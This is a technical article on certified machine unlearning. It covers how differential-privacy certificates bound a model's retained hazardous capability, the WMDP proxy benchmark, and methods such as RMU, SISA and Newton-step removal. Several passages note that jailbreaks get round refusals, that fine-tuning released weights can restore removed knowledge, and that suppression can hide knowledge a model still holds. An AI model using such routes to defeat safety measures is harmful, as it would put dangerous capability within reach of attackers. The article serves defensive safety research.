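# Certified unlearning and the hazardous capability a model may keep

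## What unlearning is asked to do, from privacy requests to dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove training data and its effects from an existing model. In certified unlearning, the developer also gives a mathematical proof that the altered model is statistically close to one that never had access to the deleted data. The field grew out of privacy concerns. More recently, researchers have also proposed unlearning for the rather different job of keeping AI models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems.

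### Training, and why deletion is hard

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers start with random weights, feed in text, and compare the model's prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows. The size of the error is called the loss. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 501.3 billion weights for the Beam model and 23.8 trillion tokens for the first stage of its training.

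Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. It changes the same weights as the original training, by the same kind of procedure. Companies use it to make a raw model follow instructions or to specialise it for medicine or law. Anyone else with access to the weights can fine-tune the model too.

Each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so the effect of one page spreads across the whole model and mixes with the effects of everything else. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an operator can find a record and delete it. The training examples to be removed from a model form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. A developer can discard the model and retrain from scratch, which means running the training procedure again, from a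 new random start, on the retain set alone. Researchers usually judge an unlearned model by comparing it with this retrained model.

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two retraining runs on the same retain set will give two slightly different models. "The model that never saw the data" is therefore a range of possible models, some more likely than others, which is why certificates are probabilistic.

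Retraining is also slow and expensive. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, already estimated that retraining a modern model could take up to several weeks and cost up to millions of dollars. In principle, every new deletion request requires another run. Most unlearning research is an attempt to get the same result as retraining without the time and expense.

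### From erasure requests to dangerous knowledge

Cao and Yang named the problem in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. One of their motives was privacy, a year after the European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results. Another was security, because the operator of a malware detector needs to remove any false examples that an attacker slips into its training data. They also described a member of their laboratory who lent a laptop to a friend. The friend searched for a television quiz show, and the owner's phone kept showing news about it even after the owner had deleted the search.

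They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on the training data only through a small number of sums. To remove an example, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For one detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. The method works for many simple algorithms, but not for large neural networks, whose training does not reduce to a few such sums.

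The legal pressure grew in 2016, when the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Exceptions include freedom of expression and scientific research. The article covers "personal data" and does not specifically address trained models, but machine learning researchers took it as a reason to work on unlearning. cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post on one of the best-known early papers, starts from the question of what an organisation should do with its models when users ask it to delete data they had earlier agreed to share.

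The law is still unsettled on how erasure rights apply to trained models. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the guidance and found that regulators and scholars disagree. The European Data Protection Board holds that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, which suggests that erasure rights may extend to the weights. France's regulator accepts that the very high cost of retraining can justify refusing a request. Some legal scholars argue instead that Article 17 gives people a basis for demanding full retraining, because they regard it as the only method with a proven guarantee.

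In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced dangerous knowledge as a candidate for unlearning. They pointed out weaknesses in the alternatives. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get round the refusals (jailbreaks). Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but someone can put it back by fine-tuning. They reasoned that if the model no longer had the knowledge, a successful jailbreak would yield nothing useful.

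Both requests are called unlearning, but they are satisfied by different things. A person who asks for erasure can point to the records, and the request is met once those records no longer influence the model, whatever else the model can do. A developer worried about bioweapons wants to remove an ability, and removing the influence of documents is only a means to that end. Nobody has a complete list of the texts from which a model learned virology, so Li and colleagues assembled a substitute forget set from biology papers in the PubMed database and security material on the code-sharing site GitHub, hoping that the effect would generalise to the whole domain. Removing a concept is much less well defined than removing the influence of specific examples (untraining, for short), and Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn an aim like "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" into a precise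 instruction for an algorithm.

### Measuring hazardous capability by proxy

A model's hazardous capability is its ability to give real help with causing serious harm. Researchers can't measure this directly and in public, because a good test of bioweapons knowledge would itself be a bioweapons resource, so they use substitutes. The standard one in unlearning work is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released with their proposal. It contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cyber security.

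Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. They worked from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to pass through. The questions target specialist material that is a precursor to dangerous knowledge, a component of it, or closely related to it. This material is more advanced than textbook biology, which a model should keep, but stops short of actual weapons instructions, which the writers left out. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything they judged sensitive.

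Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. Treating a low score as stronger evidence than a high one is sensible for ordinary models. It is less reliable for models that someone has deliberately altered to score badly, because suppression, which stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold, also produces a low score.

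A high score can overstate what a model knows, because some questions can be answered from the options alone, without reading the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered data, sets aside every biology question that three other models could answer this way, which leaves 868. Multiple-choice questions also don't test some abilities an attacker would want from a capable assistant, such as interpreting images or using software tools. Scores are now high even for models that anyone can download. The smallest model in the 2024 paper, Zephyr-7B, got 63.7% on the biology questions, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, both of which are downloadable.

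At least one good experiment has tested how much practical help such knowledge gives. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group. However, the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In a pooled analysis done after the fact, the gain on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

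So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and its models, from the summer of 2025, are old for this field. It is still decent evidence that models chosen for their strong biology scores helped novices in the lab much less than those scores might suggest. Likewise, even a real drop in a WMDP score after unlearning may be a poor guide to how much the practical danger has changed.

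### Exact, certified and uncertified methods

Exact removal gives the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as retraining from scratch without the removed data. The simplest method is to do that retraining. Other methods need less computation because they organise the original training so that only part of it has to be redone, for instance by splitting the data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each. Developers have to plan for this before training, and Bogen and colleagues note that they cannot add it to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

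Certified approximate removal leaves the existing model in place and changes its weights, typically with some added random noise. The developer then supplies a certificate, a proof that the result and the reference model are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, which means roughly that no test can tell them apart with much confidence. The idea comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what published results reveal about any one person. Nearly all of these methods, according to Bogen and colleagues, were built for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and they do not transfer readily to models that generate text. ("Certified deletion" in quantum cryptography is a different thing: there the holder of a quantum-encrypted message proves to its sender that they have destroyed it.)

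Most work on dangerous knowledge uses methods with no certificate. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, fine-tunes a few layers of the model so that hazardous text produces large internal signals in a fixed random direction. The later layers cannot process these signals properly. The training loss also includes a term that keeps the signals for ordinary text close to their original values.

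Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) works on the model's outputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed it in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) to replace gradient ascent, which reverses training to raise the loss on the forget set and soon reduces the model's output to gibberish. NPO also makes the forget set's text less probable, but each example affects the update less as it becomes improbable compared with the original model, so the damage builds up far more slowly.

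RMU looked impressive on the benchmark. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cyber security, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, which is closely related to the material RMU targeted. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

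They also tested whether the altered model still contained the answers by training simple classifiers on its internal signals. These did only slightly better than chance, which is some evidence of removal, though simple classifiers can miss knowledge that is there. They conceded that a method that changes only three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and that RMU does not prevent relearning, the return of removed knowledge after fine-tuning, once the weights are public. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still tests a new technique on WMDP, with RMU as the baseline. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field up to the middle of 2026, focusing on methods that fine-tune the model, and found none that reliably matches a model retrained without the forget set.

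### Who can do what to a model

How much protection unlearning offers depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone who uses a model through a chat window or an API can send prompts, read the replies and try as many jailbreaks as the provider allows. But the weights stay on the provider's machines, and the provider can filter the traffic, close the account or replace the model.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training examples, the company runs the training, and the customer can use the changed model but never holds its weights. An attacker could use such a service to alter the model, but the company has a chance to inspect the data. Li and colleagues suggest that the company could also apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result. They would give ordinary users the unlearned model and vetted virologists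 or security professionals the full one.

These constraints do not apply to anyone who has downloaded the weights. They can read every number in the model, remove filters, fine-tune on whatever they like for as long as they can pay for the computing, and pass the result on. The developer cannot recall the copy and often will not know it exists. Grasshoff and colleagues call these untracked descendants "models in the dark" and observe that participants in the supply chain rarely know of anyone more than one step away. Shankar and colleagues write that most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send prompts, which understates the threat in most real deployments.

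A certificate concerns the influence of particular records, which is roughly what a person making a privacy request wants removed. With dangerous knowledge, the worry is what someone could deliberately extract from the model, possibly after weeks of further training on their own hardware. Does a proof about deleted data limit what the model can still do?

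## What the certificate says, and the bound on capability that follows

A certificate limits what an unlearned model can do, but only relative to the reference model, which is trained without the forget set. Two numbers from differential privacy, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), set how closely the two must match. If models trained without the forget set would almost never pass a test of dangerous knowledge, the unlearned model will probably fail it too. If they would nearly always pass, a strong certificate guarantees that the unlearned model will probably pass as well.

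### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a random procedure that takes in a dataset and produces an output, which might be a table of statistics or a trained model. Take two datasets that are the same except for one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if every kind of output is about as likely on one dataset as on the other, so that nobody who sees the output can infer much about whether that record was in the data. Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

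Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the output falls in S when the procedure runs on D, and e is about 2.718. The parameter ε is zero or more and limits the ratio between the two probabilities. One can be up to about 1.1 times the other at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and 22,000 times at ε = 10, which is too loose to be useful for most purposes. D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions.

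A survey technique for embarrassing questions shows how this works. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no will say it one time in four. Each reply is at most three times as likely from one kind of person as from the other, so e^ε = 3 (ε is about 1.1) and δ = 0. A single "yes" is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the organiser can estimate from many replies what proportion of people have yes as their true answer.

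The parameter δ allows for rare failures of the ratio limit, and it has to be very small. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, a developer could retrain from scratch 99 times in 100, release the original model with nothing removed the other time, and still meet the standard for unlearning. The calculations below use δ = 10^−5, or one in 100,000.

### From privacy to unlearning

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, carried this comparison over to deletion. Write A for the training algorithm, D for the full training data and F for the forget set, so that D∖F is the retain set. An unlearning algorithm U takes the original model A(D), the data and the forget set, and produces a new model. Call this unlearned model X, and call the retrained model A(D∖F) Y. Both are random. The algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

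Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ

Definitions of unlearning state both inequalities because X and Y come from different procedures and are not interchangeable. Retraining from scratch satisfies both with ε = δ = 0.

If the training algorithm is already differentially private, the developer can leave the model unchanged when removing an example, since no single example had much effect on it. Guo and colleagues point out that a model can also allow removal without being differentially private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, is not differentially private, yet its operator can remove an example perfectly by deleting it from the store. They regard differential privacy as a very strong condition that greatly reduces most models' accuracy, and certified removal as a compromise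 between differential privacy and constant retraining.

Their basic definition covers removing a single example. A forget set of dangerous documents could contain thousands, and a guarantee for each document is much weaker than a guarantee for all of them together. Under ordinary differential privacy, ε grows in proportion to the number of records, so ε = 0.1 for one document becomes ε = 10 for a hundred. The relevant ε for hazardous knowledge is therefore that of the whole forget set.

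*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) extended the definition to a stream of requests. The two inequalities must hold after every addition or deletion, for any starting dataset and any sequence of requests fixed in advance. The paper also distinguishes the model the developer publishes from the one the developer keeps. In some of its methods, only the published model meets the guarantee, and the secret internal version may still carry traces of the deleted data. The standard guarantee also doesn't cover an observer who sees the model both before and after a deletion. This is a practical problem for dangerous knowledge, because anyone who downloaded the original model still has that model.

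Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, gave a looser definition that covers several earlier ones. They require only that some algorithm exists which has no access to the forget set and whose output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the unlearned model. Nobody has to run this algorithm. If it is plain retraining, the result is the definition from 2020. They mostly use a different reference algorithm, which trains on the retain set and then applies the same unlearning step with nothing to forget. This is in line with Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. Koloskova and colleagues use this reference because their unlearning step adds random noise to the weights, and a plain retrained model might be easy to tell apart just because it has no noise.

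Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, allow still more freedom, letting the reference be any random model that is independent of the deleted record. Their example is a mechanism that answers every deletion request with the same untrained model. This is useless but reveals nothing about the deleted data, so they think a definition of deletion should accept it. Definitions that require retraining reject it. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses the same extreme case to show why a speed target needs an accuracy target as well. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, also object to imitating perfect retraining, but they are concerned about the data that is not deleted.

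How much a certificate limits hazardous capability depends largely on the choice of reference model. An untrained reference model has no dangerous abilities, while a model retrained on everything except a few thousand virology papers might have many. Two certificates with the same ε and δ can therefore give very different assurances about hazardous capability.

### What the probabilities cover

The probabilities in the definition are over runs of training and unlearning, which vary because of the randomness of training and any noise the unlearning step adds. If a developer produced the reference model 1,000 times and 20 of those models passed a hazard test, the probability of passing would be about 0.02. This is different from one model that gives a dangerous answer to 2% of prompts.

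S can be any set of models, so it can be defined by how models respond to prompts. It could be every setting of the weights that scores above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, or every setting that gives a working answer to at least one of a million jailbreaks. Each model is either in S or outside it (apart from any randomness in how the model picks its words, which causes no difficulty). The certificate limits how much more often unlearning runs produce a model in S than reference runs do.

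Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, give two ways to interpret such guarantees, and both carry over to unlearning. The frequentist interpretation limits how well a test can distinguish unlearned models from reference models. At ε = 1, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of reference models as unlearned can correctly flag at most about 13.6% of unlearned ones. Under the Bayesian interpretation, at the same ε, someone who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be the unlearned one or the reference can end up at most about 73% sure which it is, however long they study its weights, ignoring the tiny allowance for δ.

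### Post-processing and unlimited queries

The definition concerns a model's weights, but its guarantee extends to what people can do with them, which is the worry. This is because post-processing, meaning anything someone does to a released model without further access to the random draw that produced it, cannot weaken the certificate.

The proof is short. Let f be any fixed procedure that takes in a model and returns a result, and let S be a set of results. Let T be the set of models for which f returns something in S. Then f(X) is in S exactly when X is in T, so

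Pr[f(X) ∈ S] = Pr[X ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(Y) ∈ S] + δ

Swapping X and Y in the same steps gives the other direction. If f is randomized, the argument holds for each outcome of its random choices, and so it holds on average over those outcomes.

A certificate covers unlimited queries to one released model because answering them doesn't use the training data again. Suppose an attacker sends a million prompts and chooses each one based on earlier replies. The whole conversation is still the result of one procedure applied to one set of weights, so the same ε and δ cover all of it. When an analyst repeatedly queries a confidential database, however, each answer is a new calculation on the records, and k answers at ε each can add up to kε.

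The comparison must subject both models to the same attack, however. If the attacker gets a million attempts on the unlearned model, the reference model must also face a million attempts. More effort does not change ε or δ, but it can raise the chance that the attack succeeds on the reference model. The same holds for an attacker who fine-tunes the model, a case that needs longer treatment.

The procedure f must also work from the released model alone. The proof does not cover an attacker who has a copy of the original model, a record of the noise or the developer's secret internal state. Neel and colleagues show that, even when everything else goes right, the guarantee for their own methods weakens to 2ε and 2δ against an observer who sees the models before and after a deletion, and that some other methods give no protection against such an observer.

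### The bound on capability

Choose a hazard test with a definite result, such as a score above some threshold. Let p be the probability that the reference model passes and q the probability that the unlearned model passes. Passing is an event, so the definition gives

q ≤ e^ε · p + δ

Failing is an event too. The reference model fails with probability 1 − p and the unlearned model with probability 1 − q, so 1 − p ≤ e^ε(1 − q) + δ. Rearranging this gives

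q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − p − δ)

Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies:

q ≤ min(e^ε · p + δ, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − p − δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, if the reference model passes 2% of the time, the unlearned model passes at most 5.4% of the time. If the reference model's pass rate p is one half, e^ε · p is above 1 and doesn't limit the unlearned model's pass rate q, but applying the same guarantee to the failure rate gives q ≤ 0.82. This second limit is the tighter one when p is above 1/(1 + e^ε), which is about 0.27 here.

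These limits are the tightest that ε and δ alone can give. Suppose two procedures can each produce only two models, one that passes the test and one that fails. Any p and q that satisfy the inequalities for passing and failing make those procedures (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, so every value within the limits is possible. A particular unlearning method may well do better than its certificate requires, but showing that takes evidence beyond the certificate.

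If the reference model never passes (p = 0), q is at most δ, however large ε is. But a developer can't establish that p is zero by testing a few models. If ten reference models all failed, p could still be as high as 0.26 at 95% confidence, and with ε = 1 that allows q to reach about 0.70. To estimate p convincingly, the developer therefore needs many more runs, or some other reason to think that models trained without the forget set lack the ability.

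The bound also covers average scores, because an average can be calculated from the probabilities of exceeding each possible score. Suppose reference models average 30% on a set of questions. Unlearned models would then average at most about 33% with ε = 0.1, but could average as high as 74% with ε = 1.

### When the reference model has the capability

The inequalities also put a floor under q, which discussions of unlearning for safety seldom mention. The unlearned model's chance of failing can be at most e^ε times the reference model's chance of failing, plus δ. In addition, the reference model's chance of passing can be at most e^ε times the unlearned model's, plus δ. Together these give

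q ≥ max(1 − e^ε(1 − p) − δ, e^(−ε)(p − δ))

With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the reference model fails 10% of the time, so the unlearned model fails at most about 11% of the time and q is at least about 0.889. The developer has then proved that the capability is very likely still there. The full range for q, with δ = 10^−5 throughout, looks like this:

| | p = 0.02 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
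| ε = 0.1 | 0.018 to 0.022 | 0.452 to 0.548 | 0.889 to 0.910 |
| ε = 1 | 0.007 to 0.054 | 0.184 to 0.816 | 0.728 to 0.963 |
| ε = 3 | 0.001 to 0.402 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.045 to 0.995 |

The floor is desirable for privacy, because a company that deletes one customer's records wants the model to keep its other abilities, and a tight certificate ensures that it does. For hazardous knowledge, a tight certificate is good news when p is small but bad news when p is large. Loosening it to ε = 3 doesn't help much, because the certificate then allows the capability to disappear but gives no reason to think that it has.

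It also follows that a developer cannot get a tight certificate by making a model forget more than retraining would. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, compared unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with half of the photographs in one category as the forget set. Retrained classifiers got 9.5% of the forget set wrong on average. Classifiers unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, got 61.4% wrong. Results hardly varied across three trials. If such a gap appears on essentially every run, then "gets more than half of the forget set wrong" is an event with p near 0 and q near 1, and no certificate with a small δ can hold. For the same reason, (ε, δ)-unlearning rules out a method that drives hazardous ability far below the level of models that never had the forget set, even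 though a safety team may want exactly that.

Some definitions are weaker. Chourasia and Shah note that an earlier variant by Gupta and colleagues, designed for users who choose their deletions after seeing the model's outputs, requires indistinguishability in only one direction. Suppose a certificate limits the unlearned model's probabilities by the reference model's, but not the other way around. The floor of 0.889 still holds, because it comes from applying that inequality to the probability of failing the test. For p = 0.5 and ε = 1, the limit of 0.82 no longer holds, and the certificate allows q to be anything from 0 to 1.

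### Do nearby weights mean similar behaviour?

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) reject this approach in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They argue that even if a model is close to a retrained one, or certifiably indistinguishable from it, its outputs are not guaranteed, because a small change in a model's weights can greatly change what it does.

They show this convincingly for weights. In one experiment, they took five trained image classifiers and flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer, keeping the overall change to at most 2% of the size of the full set of weights. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by 19.5 percentage points, and ConvNeXt-T's dropped by 81.9, to almost zero. In another, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 31.7%.

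However, under Alkhatib and colleagues' formal definition, a certificate limits how far apart two distributions are, not how far apart two sets of weights are. Normally trained copies of ConvNeXt-T would almost never get fewer than half of the images right, while copies with the flipped signs almost always would. The two distributions are therefore about as far apart as they can be, so a certificate with small ε and δ forbids the sign-flipped model.

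Guo and colleagues had already warned against confusing closeness between weights with closeness between distributions. They describe a linear model in which each training example affects one weight, which is zero if the example was absent. An unlearning method that leaves this weight tiny but not zero produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the example was in the training data. Conversely, two retraining runs on the same data can end with weights far apart, even though both are draws from the same distribution and so ε and δ are zero.

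Alkhatib and colleagues have one piece of evidence about a certified method. They compared saliency maps for a single forgotten photograph from a model unlearned with one of Koloskova and colleagues' methods and from a retrained model. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model. The two maps look clearly different, but they are only one draw from each distribution, and without maps from several retrained models we can't know how much such maps normally vary.

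Indistinguishability therefore does constrain outputs, contrary to the objection, since outputs are post-processing of the weights. A narrower version of the objection is right, because the certificate limits harmful outputs only relative to p, which may be high or unknown. Alkhatib and colleagues observe that researchers often end up retraining a model anyway to check that unlearning worked, which defeats the purpose. They would prefer a direct statistical guarantee on how often the deployed model produces something harmful. The noise experiment also gives the objection some support, because certified methods usually add noise too. If the reference model goes through the same noisy step, a certificate can hold perfectly while both models are badly damaged.

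### Residual knowledge under perturbed inputs

Hsu and colleagues accept that post-processing preserves indistinguishability, but argue that an unlearned model can still be told apart from a retrained one on slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples. They take a photograph from the forget set, add small random changes, and measure how often each model still assigns the right category. Their measure of residual knowledge is the unlearned model's success rate divided by the retrained model's, so a ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model classifies the altered copies correctly more often. On CIFAR-10, with changes small enough to be hard to see, they found residual knowledge for over 7% of the forgotten photographs.

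To calculate this ratio, Hsu and colleagues fix one unlearned model and one retrained model, so the only remaining randomness is in the changes to the photograph. A certificate limits how much unlearning and retraining runs can differ in how often they produce models with a given property. It does not constrain a comparison between two particular models, which can differ on a particular photograph even when ε and δ are both zero. Exact unlearning makes the distributions of the two models identical, but Hsu and colleagues write as though it would make the models themselves identical.

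The natural control would compare two retrained models. They would presumably disagree about some altered photographs, and on some of those the ratio would be above 1 by chance. Hsu and colleagues define the retrained model's ratio as 1 and leave it off their graphs, so readers can't tell how much of the 7% is ordinary variation between runs.

They also offer a proof that such disagreements are inevitable under a certificate. The proof starts from a lemma that the odds between the two distributions differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε) with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which is about 3 in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5. It then treats this upper bound as the actual probability. That can't be right in general, because two identical distributions satisfy the definition for any ε and δ, and their odds never differ. The main result also assumes that the two models agree on at most half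 of all possible inputs, which is already a great deal of disagreement.

A version of their experiment could test a certificate properly. A tester would pick a photograph, run both retraining and unlearning many times, and count how often each produces a model that recognises more than half of the altered copies. If the unlearned models' frequency clearly exceeded e^ε times the retrained models' frequency, plus δ, the certificate would be false. This would take a lot of computation but be feasible for small image classifiers, and it would be much harder for a large language model.

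Their results so far are more informative about methods that have no certificate. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set left the average ratio across the whole forget set about as high as in the original model, which is unlikely to be due to chance on a few photographs. A variant that adds noise to each fine-tuning step, and can be certified under some assumptions about the loss, left considerably less residual knowledge.

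## How certificates are obtained, and what they cost

A developer can earn a certificate by redoing the part of the training that the forget set affected, this time without that data, so that none of its influence remains. The developer can instead prove a limit on how far the forget set can have moved the weights, then add enough random noise to mask a difference of that size. Retraining takes computing time, and noise lowers accuracy. Methods that need less computation or lose less accuracy usually assume more about the model or the data.

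### Retraining on partitioned data

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) is the best-known version of retraining by shards. The developer combines the predictions of the separate models, for example by majority vote. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. To remove an example, the developer retrains only that shard's model, starting from the copy saved just before the example's slice was added. With 20 equal shards, one removal takes at most about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

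Guo and colleagues note that this approach achieves ε = 0. It works for any model and requires no assumptions about the loss. However, the developer must keep the retain set and all the saved copies. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data, which would probably make a language model much worse.

The savings also disappear when the forget set is large. If 100 documents are scattered at random over 20 shards, an average of about 0.1 shards contain none of them, so the developer must retrain nearly everything. A developer who had put all the biology papers in one shard could drop that shard's model, but would have to know before training which texts would later count as dangerous. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) proposes model merging as a way to remove fine-tuning data exactly, but this would leave in place whatever the model learned in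 its original training.

### A Newton step for convex models

The method of Guo and colleagues is for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. It needs a convex loss, which means that a graph of the loss against the weights is shaped like a bowl. They add a penalty on large weights so that the bowl has exactly one lowest point, and training finds that point, w\*. Removing an example changes the bowl slightly and moves the lowest point. Newton's method estimates the new position from the slope and curvature at the old one:

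w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the removed example's contribution to the slope at w\*, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss on the retain set. In least-squares regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so one step reaches the retrained model exactly. In logistic regression one step only gets close, and the small slope remaining there could reveal the removed example.

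To hide the leftover slope, the developer tilts the loss by a random amount before the original training, adding a term b·w in which each entry of b is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An observer who doesn't know b can't tell a leftover slope from a slightly different tilt. If β is an upper limit on the leftover slope, the certificate holds as long as

β ≤ σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

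The right-hand side works as a removal budget. Each removal adds to β, and when the total exceeds the budget, the developer has to retrain. Adding more noise increases the budget but makes the model less accurate.

The worst-case limit on the leftover slope shrinks as the dataset grows and rises with the number of removals. It rises in proportion to that number if the developer removes examples one at a time, and roughly with the square of that number if the developer removes them all in one step. For 24,453 documents, the square is about 600 million. Limits calculated from the actual data are several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case limits, but still well above the true leftover slope.

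The method works well within its assumptions. On a scene-recognition task with a million photographs, allowing for more than 10,000 removals reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. But the method removed data only from the linear classifier, which sat on top of a large network that other people had trained on public images. A language model learns virology in the large network, so a certificate covering only the last layer would leave that knowledge in place.

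If the forget set was also used to train the large network, Guo and colleagues require that network to be trained with differential privacy. They tested this on photographs of house numbers, allowing up to ten removals. At ε of about 0.1, a network trained entirely with differential privacy classified 22.7% of the digits correctly, while a differentially private network with a linear layer on top that supported certified removal classified 71.2% correctly.

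Later work has found that the Newton step can be unreliable even for convex models. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that, when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, one step is unreliable even for removing a single example, while two steps are enough for a small, fixed number of removals. The method also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the training loss. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) found that after 1,000 training steps on a regression task, the Newton certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The certificate became competitive only after about 5,000 steps.

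Neural networks are harder because their loss has many low points and the developer can't say which one retraining would reach. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would also have about 5 × 10^19 entries. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports second-order certificates for image networks up to ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. In one test, the unlearned model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, differed from a retrained model's by 4.1 points, compared with 11.2 for an earlier certified method. Koloskova and colleagues point out that earlier certificates for neural networks relied on properties such as the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how fast its slope can change. Most of these methods need the value of that limit to set the noise, and it is hard to calculate for a modern network.

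Nearly all these methods also need the retain set. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with similar data and adds more noise the more the two datasets differ. The proof requires a strongly convex loss and the exact statistical distance between the datasets. In practice, a developer has to estimate that distance, so the certificate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

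### Private training and the size of the forget set

A model trained with differential privacy needs no later change to forget a single document. The usual training method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate gradient (the proposed change to the weights) for each training example, shortens any gradient above a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The method doesn't need a convex or smooth loss, and the developer doesn't need the retain set later, but must add the noise from the start of training.

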